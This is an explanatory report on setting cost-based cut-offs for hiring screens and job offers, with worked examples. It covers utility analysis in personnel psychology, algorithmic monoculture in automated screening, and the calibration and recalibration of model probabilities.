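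This guarantee holds however bad the scoring model is, an advantage over the cut-off formula, which requires accurate probabilities. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) tested a version for applicants who arrive one at a time, using a public dataset of 1,500 recruitment records. With the limit on false selections set at 20%, their actual share was close to 20%. The main condition, stated in *ACS* (2025), is that past and new applicants be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A firm that starts advertising more widely breaks this condition. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) studies a similar case in drug discovery, where the past data contain many successful compounds and the new pool contains few.

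The larger problem for the firm in the example is that the method limits the share of unsuitable people on the shortlist, while the firm's 5% cut-off means it should accept shortlists made up mostly of unsuitable people. At a base rate of 10%, 80% of even the experienced applicants are unsuitable. If experience were the only evidence, a 20% limit would leave the shortlist empty. The firm would then miss every suitable applicant, which would cost more than twice as much as inviting everyone.

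The limit can also be too loose. Suppose a model ranked all 100 suitable applicants above all 900 unsuitable ones. The procedure would select the 100 and then add about 25 unsuitable applicants, because a list of 125 with 25 mistakes still meets the 20% limit. Each of those extra interviews costs $1,000 and gains nothing. The cut-off rule assesses each applicant separately, so strong candidates can't make up for a weak one.

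Conformal selection suits an employer who cares most about the quality of the list as a whole, such as a recruitment agency that has promised its client that four out of five candidates will be suitable. It can also serve other aims for the whole list, such as variety. *Diversifying Conformal Selections* (Nair, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses the most varied shortlist possible within a limit on false selections, and tests it on hiring data. An employer who judges applicants one at a time by their expected loss can't pursue variety, because the value of one applicant would depend on who else was on the list.

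## What do a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection cost in hiring?

The 19-to-1 ratio in the example applies only to choosing whom to interview. Inviting the wrong person does little harm at that stage because the firm can still reject them after the interview, whereas an applicant rejected on paper isn't considered again. When the firm later decides whether to offer someone the job, a wrong acceptance can cost more than a wrong rejection.

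### The screen and the offer

Treat the $19,000 gain from inviting a suitable applicant as what remains after paying $1,000 for the interview. By the time the firm has a finalist it has already paid for the interview, so hiring someone suitable is worth $20,000. Suppose that hiring someone unsuitable loses $20,000, and that the firm has a reserve candidate who is worth $12,000 on average. Measured from the firm's position before it decides, the outcomes are:

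| | Finalist is suitable | Finalist is not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the finalist the job | gain $20,000 | lose $20,000 |
| Hire the reserve candidate | gain $12,000 | gain $12,000 |

A wrong acceptance now costs $32,000, the difference between the two entries on the right. A wrong rejection costs $8,000, the gap between a suitable finalist and the reserve. The cut-off is 32,000 / (32,000 + 8,000), or 80%. The firm should therefore hire this finalist only if the chance of their being suitable is at least 80%, even though it should interview an applicant with a 5% chance.

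Part of that difference comes from having a reserve candidate. A reserve with an 80% chance of being suitable is worth 0.80 × $20,000 − 0.20 × $20,000 = $12,000, so the firm is in effect choosing whichever of the two is more likely to be suitable. The cost of a bad hire doesn't affect that choice, because either candidate could turn out to be one. If there is no reserve and the firm can leave the post empty at no cost, the cut-off falls to 50%. If an empty post costs $10,000, it falls to 25%. A firm that can dismiss people early, and so loses $5,000 on a bad hire instead of $20,000, should have a cut-off of 20% if it has no reserve and can leave the post empty at no cost.

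The 5% cut-off at the screen also assumes that the interview catches every unsuitable applicant and that the firm has a vacancy for every suitable one it finds. If one in twenty unsuitable applicants gets hired anyway and costs the firm $20,000, the expected cost of a wrong acceptance doubles to $2,000 and the cut-off rises to about 9.5%. If the firm has one vacancy and a good reserve candidate, missing a suitable applicant might cost $8,000, which gives a cut-off of about 11%. Both changes together raise the cut-off to only 20%.

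Approving a supplier's production process is something like the offer stage in hiring. Approving a bad process can lead to recalls and warranty claims, while rejecting a good one delays a launch. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same rule for this case. If a wrong approval costs four times as much as a wrong rejection, the manufacturer should approve only when the chance that the process falls short of the required standard is at most 20%. In the paper's simulations, taking the costs into account mainly changed decisions about processes close to that standard.

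### Published figures for a bad hire

The common claim that a bad hire costs 30% of the employee's first-year salary is attributed to the US Department of Labor but has no known primary source, so an employer filling in the table shouldn't treat it as an official estimate. 100Hires' *The True Cost of a Bad Hire and How to Avoid It*, from a company that sells recruitment software, reports looking for a Department of Labor publication with this figure and not finding one. Companies that repeat the figure also disagree on what it means. Hogan Assessments' *4 Reasons Why Bad Hires Cost So Much* gives it as "at least 30%", SocialTalent's *What is the Real Cost of a Bad Hire?* as "up to 30%", and Criteria Corp's *The Cost of a Bad Hire* as an average of about 30%.

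Other figures come from employer surveys. 100Hires cites an average loss of $14,900 per bad hire, and Criteria Corp cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of the employers hurt by a bad hire put the cost above $50,000. College Recruiter's *What does it cost an employer when they make a bad hire* (2025) calls headline averages of $15,000 to $17,000 "mostly useless for real decisions", especially for people in their first jobs. The choice of figure changes the cut-off for hiring a good deal. If leaving the post empty costs nothing and a suitable hire is worth $20,000, the cut-off is 43% when a bad hire costs $14,900, 55% at $24,000 (30% of an $80,000 salary) and 71% at $50,000.

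The cost of screening is easier to measure because it is mostly staff time, but few measurements have been published. In *An Interpretable AI Decision-Support System for Early-Stage Hiring*, Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov timed their own AI system on 64 applicants for a programming job. The system took 1.70 hours per qualified candidate found, and an experienced recruiter took 3.33 hours. The sample is small, the authors work for technology companies, and the study measured both the system and the recruiter against the recruiter's own judgements. At $100 an hour, the recruiter's time comes to $333 per qualified candidate. The $1,000 in the running example would buy ten hours at that rate, which is plausible for an interview with several members of staff but too much for a telephone call.

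### Valuing a selection method

Personnel psychologists studied these costs for decades before software vendors took an interest, though they mostly asked how much a better selection test is worth to an employer. In a review for the US Air Force, *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, Roach (1984) traces the work to tables that Taylor and Russell published in 1939.

The tables require the base rate, the validity of the test (the correlation between test scores and later job performance) and the selection ratio (the share of applicants the employer hires). With these, the employer can look up the share of hires who will be suitable. Suppose that half of all applicants are suitable, the validity is 0.5, and the firm hires the half with the highest scores. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, two thirds of its hires will be suitable, compared with half if it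 chose at random.

Roach reports two objections to the tables. Sorting employees into successes and failures discards information about how good or bad each one is, and the dividing line is arbitrary. The second is serious because moving the line changes the apparent value of the test. If the firm in the last paragraph counts only the best tenth of applicants as suitable, the same test raises the share of suitable hires from 10% to about 17%. That is a gain of 7 percentage points instead of 17, though the firm hires the same people. The tables also leave out the suitable applicants whom the employer turns away.

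Hubert Brogden removed the dividing line. In 1946 he showed that the validity of a test equals the share of the possible gain that it achieves, so that a test with a validity of 0.45 delivers 45% of what a perfect test would. In 1949 he put the gain into money. Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility Analysis*, give the formula in its modern form:

gain = N_hired × SD × r × (h / s) − N_applicants × C

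SD is the standard deviation of job performance measured in money, r is the validity, s is the selection ratio, and C is the cost of testing one applicant. The symbol h is the height of the standard normal curve at the score that a share s of applicants exceed. Dividing h by s gives the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

Suppose an employer hires the 40 highest scorers among 100 applicants, using a test with a validity (correlation with job performance) of 0.45, and one standard deviation in performance is worth $30,000 a year. Those hires average 0.97 standard deviations above the mean on the test but only 0.43 above it in performance. Each is therefore worth $13,038 a year more than someone chosen at random, which is also Cabrera and Raju's figure. The total for 40 hires is about $521,500, or about $501,500 after subtracting $200 for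 testing each of the 100 applicants.

By the same formula, an employer that hired only the top 5% of applicants would gain about $27,800 per hire from the same test. This assumes that the best applicants accept their offers, and Cabrera and Raju cite evidence that some decline.

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser built a full theory on Brogden's formula in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, published in 1957 and again in 1965. They expressed the gain per applicant instead of per hire, and argued that a test's value depends on the decision it informs, the strategy for using it, what the outcomes are worth and what testing costs. Roach calls the book the first complete application of decision theory to personnel selection. But it had little effect on employers, and Cronbach and Gleser called estimating costs the "Achilles' heel" of the approach.

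### How much is good performance worth?

The formula went unused for about thirty years because it required the standard deviation of job performance, measured in money, which was difficult to estimate. Employers know how many people they hire and what a test costs, but few know how much more a good programmer is worth than an average one.

In 1979 Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and two colleagues proposed using supervisors' estimates to calculate the standard deviation of employees' yearly value in dollars. Supervisors of computer programmers estimated what programmers at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles were worth to their agency each year, using the price of buying the same work from an outside firm as a guide. In a normal distribution, the 15th and 85th percentiles are each about one standard deviation from the average, so Schmidt and his colleagues averaged the gaps between the middle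 estimate and the other two. Using this method, they concluded that a valid aptitude test for programmers could raise productivity by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Hunter and Schmidt later offered a shortcut for estimating the standard deviation of the value of workers' output, using 40% of salary as a low estimate and 70% as a high one. Roach explains the 40% figure. Output is typically worth about twice what the worker is paid, and its standard deviation is about 20% of its value, or about 40% of pay. For a job that pays $75,000, the standard deviation is therefore between $30,000 and $52,500, and the gain per hire in the example above is between about $13,000 and $22,800.

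The methods give different results. Cabrera and Raju report that supervisors' estimates tend to be much higher than those based on salary, and that supervisors often give very different values for the same percentile. One study of an insurance company compared supervisors' estimates with sales records and found the estimates quite accurate. That result may not hold for jobs without such records, which are the jobs for which an employer most needs an estimate. Cabrera and Raju concluded in 2001 that the accuracy of all these estimates was still an open question.

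John Boudreau also pointed out in 1983 that higher output raises costs for materials and commission, and that the employer pays tax on what is left. If extra costs take 10% of the gain and tax takes 25% of the remainder, the $13,038 falls to about $8,800. Gains in later years also need discounting. But an employer that keeps using the test adds a new group of better employees each year, and Boudreau showed that counting all these groups can make the total larger than earlier estimates.

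A model that Raju, Cabrera and Lezotte published in 1996 returns to two categories of employee. It suits cases like those Karren and Bobko had found in 1983, in which supervisors only distinguish employees who meet the requirements from those who don't. The formula multiplies the difference in value between a successful and an unsuccessful employee by the increase in the share of hires who succeed. In the offer example that difference is $40,000, so raising the share from a half to two thirds is worth about $6,700 per hire. The model again divides employees at an arbitrary line, but the employer has to estimate only one difference, the same one that sets the cut-off at the offer stage.

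Even managers who receive an estimate may not act on it. Latham and Whyte (1994, *The Futility of Utility Analysis*) asked 143 experienced managers about a proposal to adopt a valid selection procedure. Those who saw an analysis showing large financial gains supported the proposal less than those who did not. Whyte and Latham repeated the experiment in 1997 with an expert available to explain the analysis, and the analysis again reduced support. The expert, Steven Cronshaw, suggested afterwards that the managers had felt they were being sold something.

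The effect may not be general. Carson, Henderson and Becker (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, did not find it in two studies with 145 and 186 participants, and a clearer explanation of the analysis made people somewhat more favourable. In a later experiment, *Utility analysis: do estimates and format matter?*, 185 managers were indifferent to the size of the dollar figure. These experiments give little reason to think that dollar estimates generally put managers off, or that a large estimate would persuade anyone. Ignoring the size of the figure may be reasonable, because two respectable methods can produce very different ones.

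Choosing a cut-off is easier than deciding whether to buy a test, because the employer needs only the ratio between the costs of a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection, and often a rough range for that ratio is enough.

### Setting a test's cut-off by expected loss

Brogden's formula assumes the number of hires is already fixed, so an employer who hasn't decided that number can't use it to set the pass mark. Thomas Mahoney and George England addressed this question in 1965. According to Roach, they criticised employers who set a pass mark to fill a fixed share of places, or to get the most classifications right, because both methods leave out the cost of mistakes. They counted three costs: the total cost of obtaining a successful candidate, the opportunity cost of rejecting one, and the cost of accepting a candidate who fails.

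The idea gained ground in the 1970s, when psychologists were arguing about what makes a test fair, a debate prompted by the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su proposed in 1975 that an employer should state how good or bad each outcome is and then select the applicants with the highest expected utility. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick supported this model in 1976 after finding fault with several rival definitions of fairness. They liked that employers would have to declare their values publicly for each group of applicants. *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (Petersen, 1976) worked out the mathematics both for employers who can accept any number of people and for those with a fixed number of places.

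Gross and Su's is a threshold model. An applicant is either above the required standard or below it, and every mistake of the same kind costs the same, as in the interview example. Someone who just misses the standard therefore counts as badly as someone who would be a disaster. van der Linden and Mellenbergh (1977), in *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function*, let the loss grow with the distance from the standard instead. Write z for an applicant's true level and d for the standard. The losses are:

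accepting: b₁(d − z) + a₁

rejecting: b₀(z − d) + a₀

The slopes b₁ and b₀ set how fast each loss grows, and a₁ and a₀ are fixed costs. Since z is unknown, the employer replaces it with m, the level it expects from an applicant with that test score. Accepting has the lower expected loss when

m ≥ d + (a₁ − a₀) / (b₀ + b₁).

The pass mark is the test score at which accepting and rejecting have equal expected losses. Van der Linden and Mellenbergh demonstrated the procedure on a statistics test taken by 167 students.

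If the fixed costs are equal, the slopes don't affect the decision, and the employer should accept anyone whose expected level reaches the standard. This is because each line covers gains as well as losses. An employer that loses b₁ for each unit by which a new hire falls short of the standard also gains b₁ for each unit by which a new hire exceeds it.

The two models can lead to different decisions about the same applicant. Suppose an applicant has an 80% chance of being worth $5,000 less than the job requires and a 20% chance of being worth $30,000 more. The applicant's expected worth is $2,000 above the requirement, so the linear model accepts. A threshold model that assigns equal losses to the two mistakes rejects, because the applicant will probably fall short. The linear model suits jobs in which an outstanding employee is worth far more than an adequate one. The threshold model is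 better where the standard is a real dividing line, such as holding a licence or being able to fly an aircraft safely. Novick and Petersen preferred a compromise, in which utility rises along a smooth S-shaped curve.

### When interview places are limited

So far the firm has been free to interview everyone above its cut-off. Now suppose that it has 1,000 applicants and time for only 50 interviews, and that each mistake costs the same whoever the applicant is. Compared with turning an applicant down, an invitation brings an expected benefit of

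p × $19,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = $20,000 × p − $1,000.

This rises with p, so the firm should rank the applicants by probability and invite the first 50. The number of places then sets the effective cut-off, which is 30% if the fiftieth applicant has a probability of 0.30. If fewer than 50 applicants reach 5%, the firm should leave the remaining places empty.

The fiftieth applicant's probability can also be used to estimate the value of another interview place. The next person on the list will usually be about as promising, so one more interview would bring an expected net benefit of $20,000 × 0.30 − $1,000 = $5,000. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to $5,000 on top of the usual $1,000, for example in overtime or for an outside interviewer. Each added place is worth less because it goes to someone further down the list, and at a probability of 5% another place is worth nothing.

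If mistakes cost more for some applicants than for others, ranking by probability can go wrong, and the firm should rank applicants by expected benefit instead. Suppose applicants for two jobs compete for the same 50 interview places. Missing a suitable engineer costs $39,000, missing a suitable clerk costs $9,000, and a wasted interview costs $1,000 for either job. Interviewing an engineer with a 0.20 probability of being suitable has an expected benefit of $7,000, while interviewing a clerk with a 0.40 probability has an expected benefit of $3,000, so the engineer should get the place.

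When costs are the same for every applicant, the model only has to rank applicants in the right order to choose whom to invite. A model that doubled everyone's probability would produce the same 50 invitations, but it would lead the firm to value an extra place at $11,000 instead of $5,000. A firm that also uses the model to decide how many interviews to hold therefore needs accurate probabilities.

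### Whose losses count

The costs so far are all the employer's, but a suitable applicant also loses something when rejected, and the firm has no financial reason to count it. Suppose that loss is $10,000, and an unsuitable applicant loses $100 in time and travel by attending an interview. Adding these amounts to the firm's own costs gives a cut-off of 1,100 / (1,100 + 29,000), or about 3.7%, so a firm that gave applicants' losses the same weight as its own would interview slightly more people.

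Cronbach distinguished these points of view in 1976. He listed ten measures of fair selection. Roach sorts them by whose interests they serve, with four for the employer, four for the applicant, and two for the applicant's group. Cronbach did not think anyone could choose between them mathematically, and warned that utility theory could not be expected to "crank out a just answer".

An applicant's loss also depends on what other employers do. If 1,000 suitable people each apply to ten firms, and each firm's screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants, there will be about 1,000 wrong rejections. If the tools make independent errors, about 650 people will be wrongly rejected at least once, and almost nobody will be rejected by all ten firms. If every firm uses the same tool with the same settings, about 100 people will be rejected by all ten firms and the other 900 or so by none.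 Each firm's expected loss is the same in both cases, so its cost matrix would not show the difference.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that screened applicants through online games between 2018 and 2022. The company's models scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection, though some employers used finer grades. On average the models rejected 42% of applications. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. If each decision had independently carried a 42% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about one in 6,000.

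Part of the explanation is that employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant rejected by one company was certain to be rejected by any other that used the same model. Twelve of the games were also common to every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against later applications.

But accurate screening would also reject some applicants repeatedly, because an applicant who is unsuitable for one job is often unsuitable for similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance, so they could not determine how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. They found that every applicant would have been recommended for at least one position if they had applied to all 1,746. Using simulated applications, they estimated that applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance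 of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Repeated rejection is also at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in a California federal court. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that Workday's software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. It says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but that each one turns on and configures the screening features itself, and that Workday "made none of the decisions". If the settings do vary that much, applicants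 face something closer to many tools than to one. The hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is set for March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people from work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. When the first firm hires its favourite candidate, the runner-up moves to the top of the next firm's list. On this view, much of the $10,000 that a rejected applicant loses goes to whoever is hired instead, and society loses only the difference in how well the two would have done the job.

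Hedden and Raghavan's argument is convincing about the number of people without jobs. It is less reassuring about a tool with a fixed pass mark, which rejects the same people no matter how many better candidates other firms have already hired. Employers might then interview lower-ranked applicants only if they run short of recommended ones. Hedden and Raghavan accept that being screened in can have some value, such as interview practice, but think it usually matters little to someone who doesn't get the job.

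They find an objection about information more convincing. Ten firms using ten different algorithms together draw on more evidence about an applicant than ten firms using the same one, and they are more likely to try out unusual candidates whom a single algorithm would always pass over. A single tool that combined the ten algorithms could do as well or better, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

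## When can a model's score be used as the probability?

A ranking can be enough to fill a fixed number of interview places, but not to apply the 5% cut-off. The cut-off applies to an applicant's chance of being suitable, so the model's output must be a probability that is roughly accurate near 5%.

### Scores, ratings and probabilities

Screening software may return a ranking score, a rating out of ten or a probability, which are easy to confuse. A ranking score only orders applicants, so one who scores 80 is more likely to be suitable than one who scores 40, but not necessarily twice as likely. If 12% of past applicants rated 7 out of 10 proved suitable, a new applicant rated 7 has a 12% chance of being suitable, not 70%, as long as the applicants and the rating method stay the same. A percentage, including one that a language model writes when asked, needs to be checked against past outcomes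 in the same way.

Many learning methods produce scores between 0 and 1 that are poor estimates of probability. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes, which treats the pieces of evidence about an applicant as independent. Its estimates are usually too close to 0 or 1, although it tends to rank cases correctly.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen suitable applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. Dividing every score by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, but it would lower an applicant's score from 20% to 2%, and the firm would reject that applicant.

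### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the cases it gives probability p, a share p turn out positive. For example, it should rain on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, as *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper also restates an older theorem that a model is calibrated if and only if nobody who treats its predictions as true probabilities could do better by responding to the same predictions differently, whatever their loss function.

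For example, suppose the model gives each of 100 applicants a 4% chance of being suitable, so the firm turns them all down. If four of them are suitable, this costs $76,000, and inviting them all would have cost $96,000. If eight are suitable, turning them all down costs $152,000 and inviting them all would have cost $92,000, so the firm would have done better to interview the applicants with this score.

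A calibrated model can still be useless. If 10% of applicants are suitable, a model that gives every applicant a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but the firm will invite all 1,000 applicants and waste $900,000, just as it would without a model. Suppose a second model gives 23.5% to 400 applicants, 94 of them suitable, and 1% to the other 600, six of them suitable. It is also perfectly calibrated, and the firm can use it to turn down the 600. The firm then wastes 306 interviews and misses six suitable people, at a total cost of $420,000.

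### When a wrong probability costs money

An inaccurate probability does no harm unless it puts the applicant on the wrong side of the cut-off. When it does, the added loss is the one calculated earlier, $20,000 times the distance between the true probability and 0.05, whatever the size of the model's error:

| Model's probability | True probability | Decision | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
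| 40% | 80% | Invite (right) | $0 |
| 1% | 4% | Turn down (right) | $0 |
| 8% | 4% | Invite (wrong) | $200 |
| 4% | 8% | Turn down (wrong) | $600 |
| 4% | 25% | Turn down (wrong) | $4,000 |

With a cut-off this low, accuracy matters most among the low probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they lead to missed candidates rather than wasted interviews.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, turns this into a test that needs only counting. Using a model is better than accepting everyone exactly when the share of positives among cases scored below the cut-off is less than the cut-off, and better than accepting no one exactly when the share among cases scored above it is greater than the cut-off. If a model scores 400 applicants below a 5% cut-off and 16 of them (4%) are suitable, turning all 400 down saves $384,000 in interviews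 and loses $304,000 in missed candidates. If 24 of them (6%) are suitable, it saves $376,000 but loses $456,000, and the firm would do better to interview everyone.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves a related result about scores that rise with the true risk. When such a score is relabelled with new probabilities, the benefit is greatest if and only if the new probabilities are calibrated at the cut-off. The firm could therefore tolerate large errors at 60% if applicants labelled 5%, its cut-off, really had a 5% chance.

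Published calibration checks don't always cover the probabilities near the decision cut-off. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* reports that observed rates followed the predictions between 0 and 3%, with some overconfidence at higher probabilities. But the model's users judged the harm of a false alarm to be about one eleventh of the benefit of a true one, which implies a cut-off of about 8%. Agreement between predicted and observed rates below 3% doesn't establish that the model is accurate at 8%.

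Checking low scores also takes a lot of data. If three of 100 applicants below the cut-off prove suitable, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 0.6% to 8.5%, which is too wide for the firm to tell whether the model is helping. With 30 out of 1,000, the interval is about 2% to 4%. The firm also needs to know how the applicants it would reject would have performed, and it seldom has that information.

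### Repairing probabilities with past outcomes

If a model ranks applicants well but its probabilities are wrong, the firm can learn a conversion from scores to probabilities. To do this, it needs data on past applicants whose outcomes it knows and whom it did not use to train the model, because a model's predictions are usually more accurate for its training cases than for new applicants.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, A and B:

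probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × score + B)).

If a model's score is the logarithm of its estimated odds and the best fit is A = 0.5 and B = 0, the model has been overconfident, and halving the log odds moves every estimate towards 50%. An estimate of 99% becomes about 91%, which doesn't change the firm's decision, but an estimate of 1% becomes about 9%, so the firm now interviews an applicant it would have rejected.

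Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, whereas Platt scaling assumes an S-shaped curve. For example, four groups of 100 past applicants, in rising order of score, might have 1%, 8%, 4% and 20% suitable. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both 6%, because 12 of their 200 applicants were suitable. This raises the third group's estimate from below the cut-off to above it, so the firm should interview applicants with scores in that range. Isotonic regression can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data, because with few cases the steps in its curve mostly reflect chance.

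Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested both repairs on five public datasets with two kinds of model. SMOTE had added artificial examples of the rarer class to the training data. Liu measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed shares across ten equal bands of probability. Platt scaling reduced this error from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025. Both errors were lower than the 0.052 for models trained on unaltered data, and the AUC hardly changed.

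These results are good, but they are averages over all probabilities. The lowest of Liu's ten bands runs from 0 to 10%, so it includes applicants on both sides of this firm's cut-off. Underestimates at 4% could cancel overestimates at 8% in the measure.

The firm could instead keep the scores as they are and search past cases for the cut-off with the lowest cost. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* does this with the German loan data and its 5-to-1 costs. Refusing loans only when the estimated chance of default was above 0.5 gave a cost of 209 on the test cases. The search chose a cut-off of 0.03, which reduced the cost to 143. With accurate probabilities, the right cut-off would have been one in six, or about 0.17. The lower value suggests that the model's probabilities were poor, though chance could also explain it in a dataset of 1,000 loans.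 When scikit-learn's developers ran the search on the cases used to train the model, they got 0.25, which they attributed to overfitting.

Tuning a cut-off corrects for a miscalibrated score only at that cut-off. An employer that uses different cut-offs for engineers and clerks would have to tune each one separately, whereas it could use a calibrated model's scores for both without tuning.

### Correcting for a different base rate

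Developers often train a model on equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, because suitable people are rare and the training data would otherwise contain few of them. If a firm then uses the model where only 10% of applicants are suitable, the model's probabilities will be much too high, but this error can be corrected exactly.

The correction is easiest in odds. In the training data the odds of being suitable were 1 to 1, and among the firm's applicants they are 1 to 9. The evidence about an applicant multiplies the base-rate odds by the same likelihood ratio in both settings, so the firm should divide the model's odds by nine. For a raw score s, the corrected probability is

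p = s / (s + 9 × (1 − s)).

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 10%. An applicant with previous experience gets a raw score of about 0.69, which becomes 20%, the same figure we got by counting at the start of this report.

The firm can find the raw score that corresponds to the cut-off by reversing the correction. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 9 to 19, which is a raw score of 9 / (9 + 19) = 9/28, or about 0.32. The firm should therefore invite anyone with a raw score of at least 0.32. If it applied 0.05 to the raw scores, it would interview everyone with more than about a 0.6% chance of being suitable.

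Elkan proves the general version for any two base rates. In odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

The proof assumes that only the base rate has changed, so suitable and unsuitable applicants each look the same as they did in the training data. Wider advertising can break this assumption. Suppose it attracts people from a related trade, raising the share of unsuitable applicants with apparently relevant experience from 20% to 40%. At a base rate of 10%, an applicant with that experience then has an 11% chance of being suitable, but the formula still gives 20%.

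Liu found that the formula also fails with SMOTE, because the artificial examples change what the rarer class looks like as well as how common it is. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out that the formula cannot correct other faults in the model either. Discarding most of the common class to balance the data can create such faults. In Liu's most unbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives for each positive, this left about 50 training cases and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. A model trained on an equally small balanced sample did just as badly, so most of the increase came from the lack of data.

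If the firm has recent outcomes, it can estimate the multiplier from them instead of calculating it. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model for predicting medium-to-giant coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease* did this for a model trained on data with extra copies of the rare cases. Before the correction, 0.054 aneurysms occurred for each one the model predicted. Adding a constant to the log odds, which multiplies all the odds by the same number, brought the ratio to 1.00, but the confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 2.00. With that much uncertainty in a hiring model, an applicant with a corrected probability of 3% might have a true probability of 6%.

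### Building the costs into training

The firm could also train a model to choose the action with the lowest expected loss directly, without first estimating probabilities. *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to do this. The decision maker states the loss for each pairing of action and outcome, converts the losses into a weight for each training case, and runs a standard method such as logistic regression with those weights. In the running example, a suitable past applicant would count 19 times as much as an unsuitable one. This has the same effect as keeping only one in 19 of the unsuitable applicants, so the firm can use the ordinary cut-off of 0.5.

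Elkan's objection to rebalancing concerned naive Bayes and decision trees. Babii and colleagues cover other methods, including logistic regression, boosting and neural networks. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that does well on the weighted training problem also produces decisions with an expected loss close to the minimum. These conditions include that the losses meet Elkan's reasonableness conditions and that no case's outcome is certain in advance. In a 2026 presentation of the same work, they name hiring as an application and explain that the problem is easier when few cases lie close to the cut-off.

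They tested the method on decisions to detain or release defendants in Broward County, Florida, with costs that depended on the alleged crime and the length of detention. Weighting reduced the total cost of logistic regression's decisions from 6,680 to 5,909, although the AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.67. A weighted neural network reduced the cost to 5,442. The unweighted models treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so the comparison measures the gain over ignoring the costs. An employer who already applies a cost-based cut-off to calibrated probabilities should expect a smaller gain.

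A breast cancer example is closer to that comparison. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) compared four models for deciding whom to offer a preventive drug. The recommended cut-offs for that decision range from 1.66% to 3%, and one model was trained with an internal threshold of 2%. That model had the highest average loss of the four over all possible cut-offs, but its loss was about 18% lower than the others' within the recommended range.

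Weighting can help when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because it makes the model fit best near the cut-off. It suits an employer whose error costs are settled and who wants only a yes or no. Fitting probabilities first is better when the costs are disputed or likely to change, because the employer can then adjust the cut-off without refitting the model. An employer also needs probabilities to decide how many interviews to hold or which doubtful cases to refer to a person. With enough data and a flexible model, the two approaches should lead to nearly the same decisions.

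### Measuring probabilities by the decisions they lead to

An employer choosing between two models wants to know which one's probabilities lead to decisions with lower expected loss. Accuracy and AUC are poor guides to this, because accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight and AUC doesn't measure calibration. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that these two measures were the most common.

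Proper scoring rules do better. They give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for suitable and 0 for unsuitable.

The Brier score is proportional to an average of decision losses. If the losses are scaled so that interviewing an unsuitable applicant has a loss of c and rejecting a suitable one has a loss of 1 − c, the cut-off for an interview is a probability of c. An unsuitable applicant with a predicted probability p of being suitable is interviewed whenever c is below p. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, the loss is p²/2. A suitable applicant with the same prediction is rejected whenever c is above p, and the average loss is (1 − p)²/2. Both are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average loss over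 all values of c.

Shuford and colleagues derived this kind of result in 1966, and Mark Schervish interpreted it in terms of decisions in 1989. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) summarizes Schervish's general result as showing that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of cost-weighted errors, with the best cut-off used for each cost ratio. The rules differ in how much weight they give each ratio. Log loss, another common rule, gives more weight than the Brier score to very high and very low cut-offs. David Hand showed that the AUC of a calibrated model is the same kind of average, but with weights that come from the model's own scores, not from anyone's costs.

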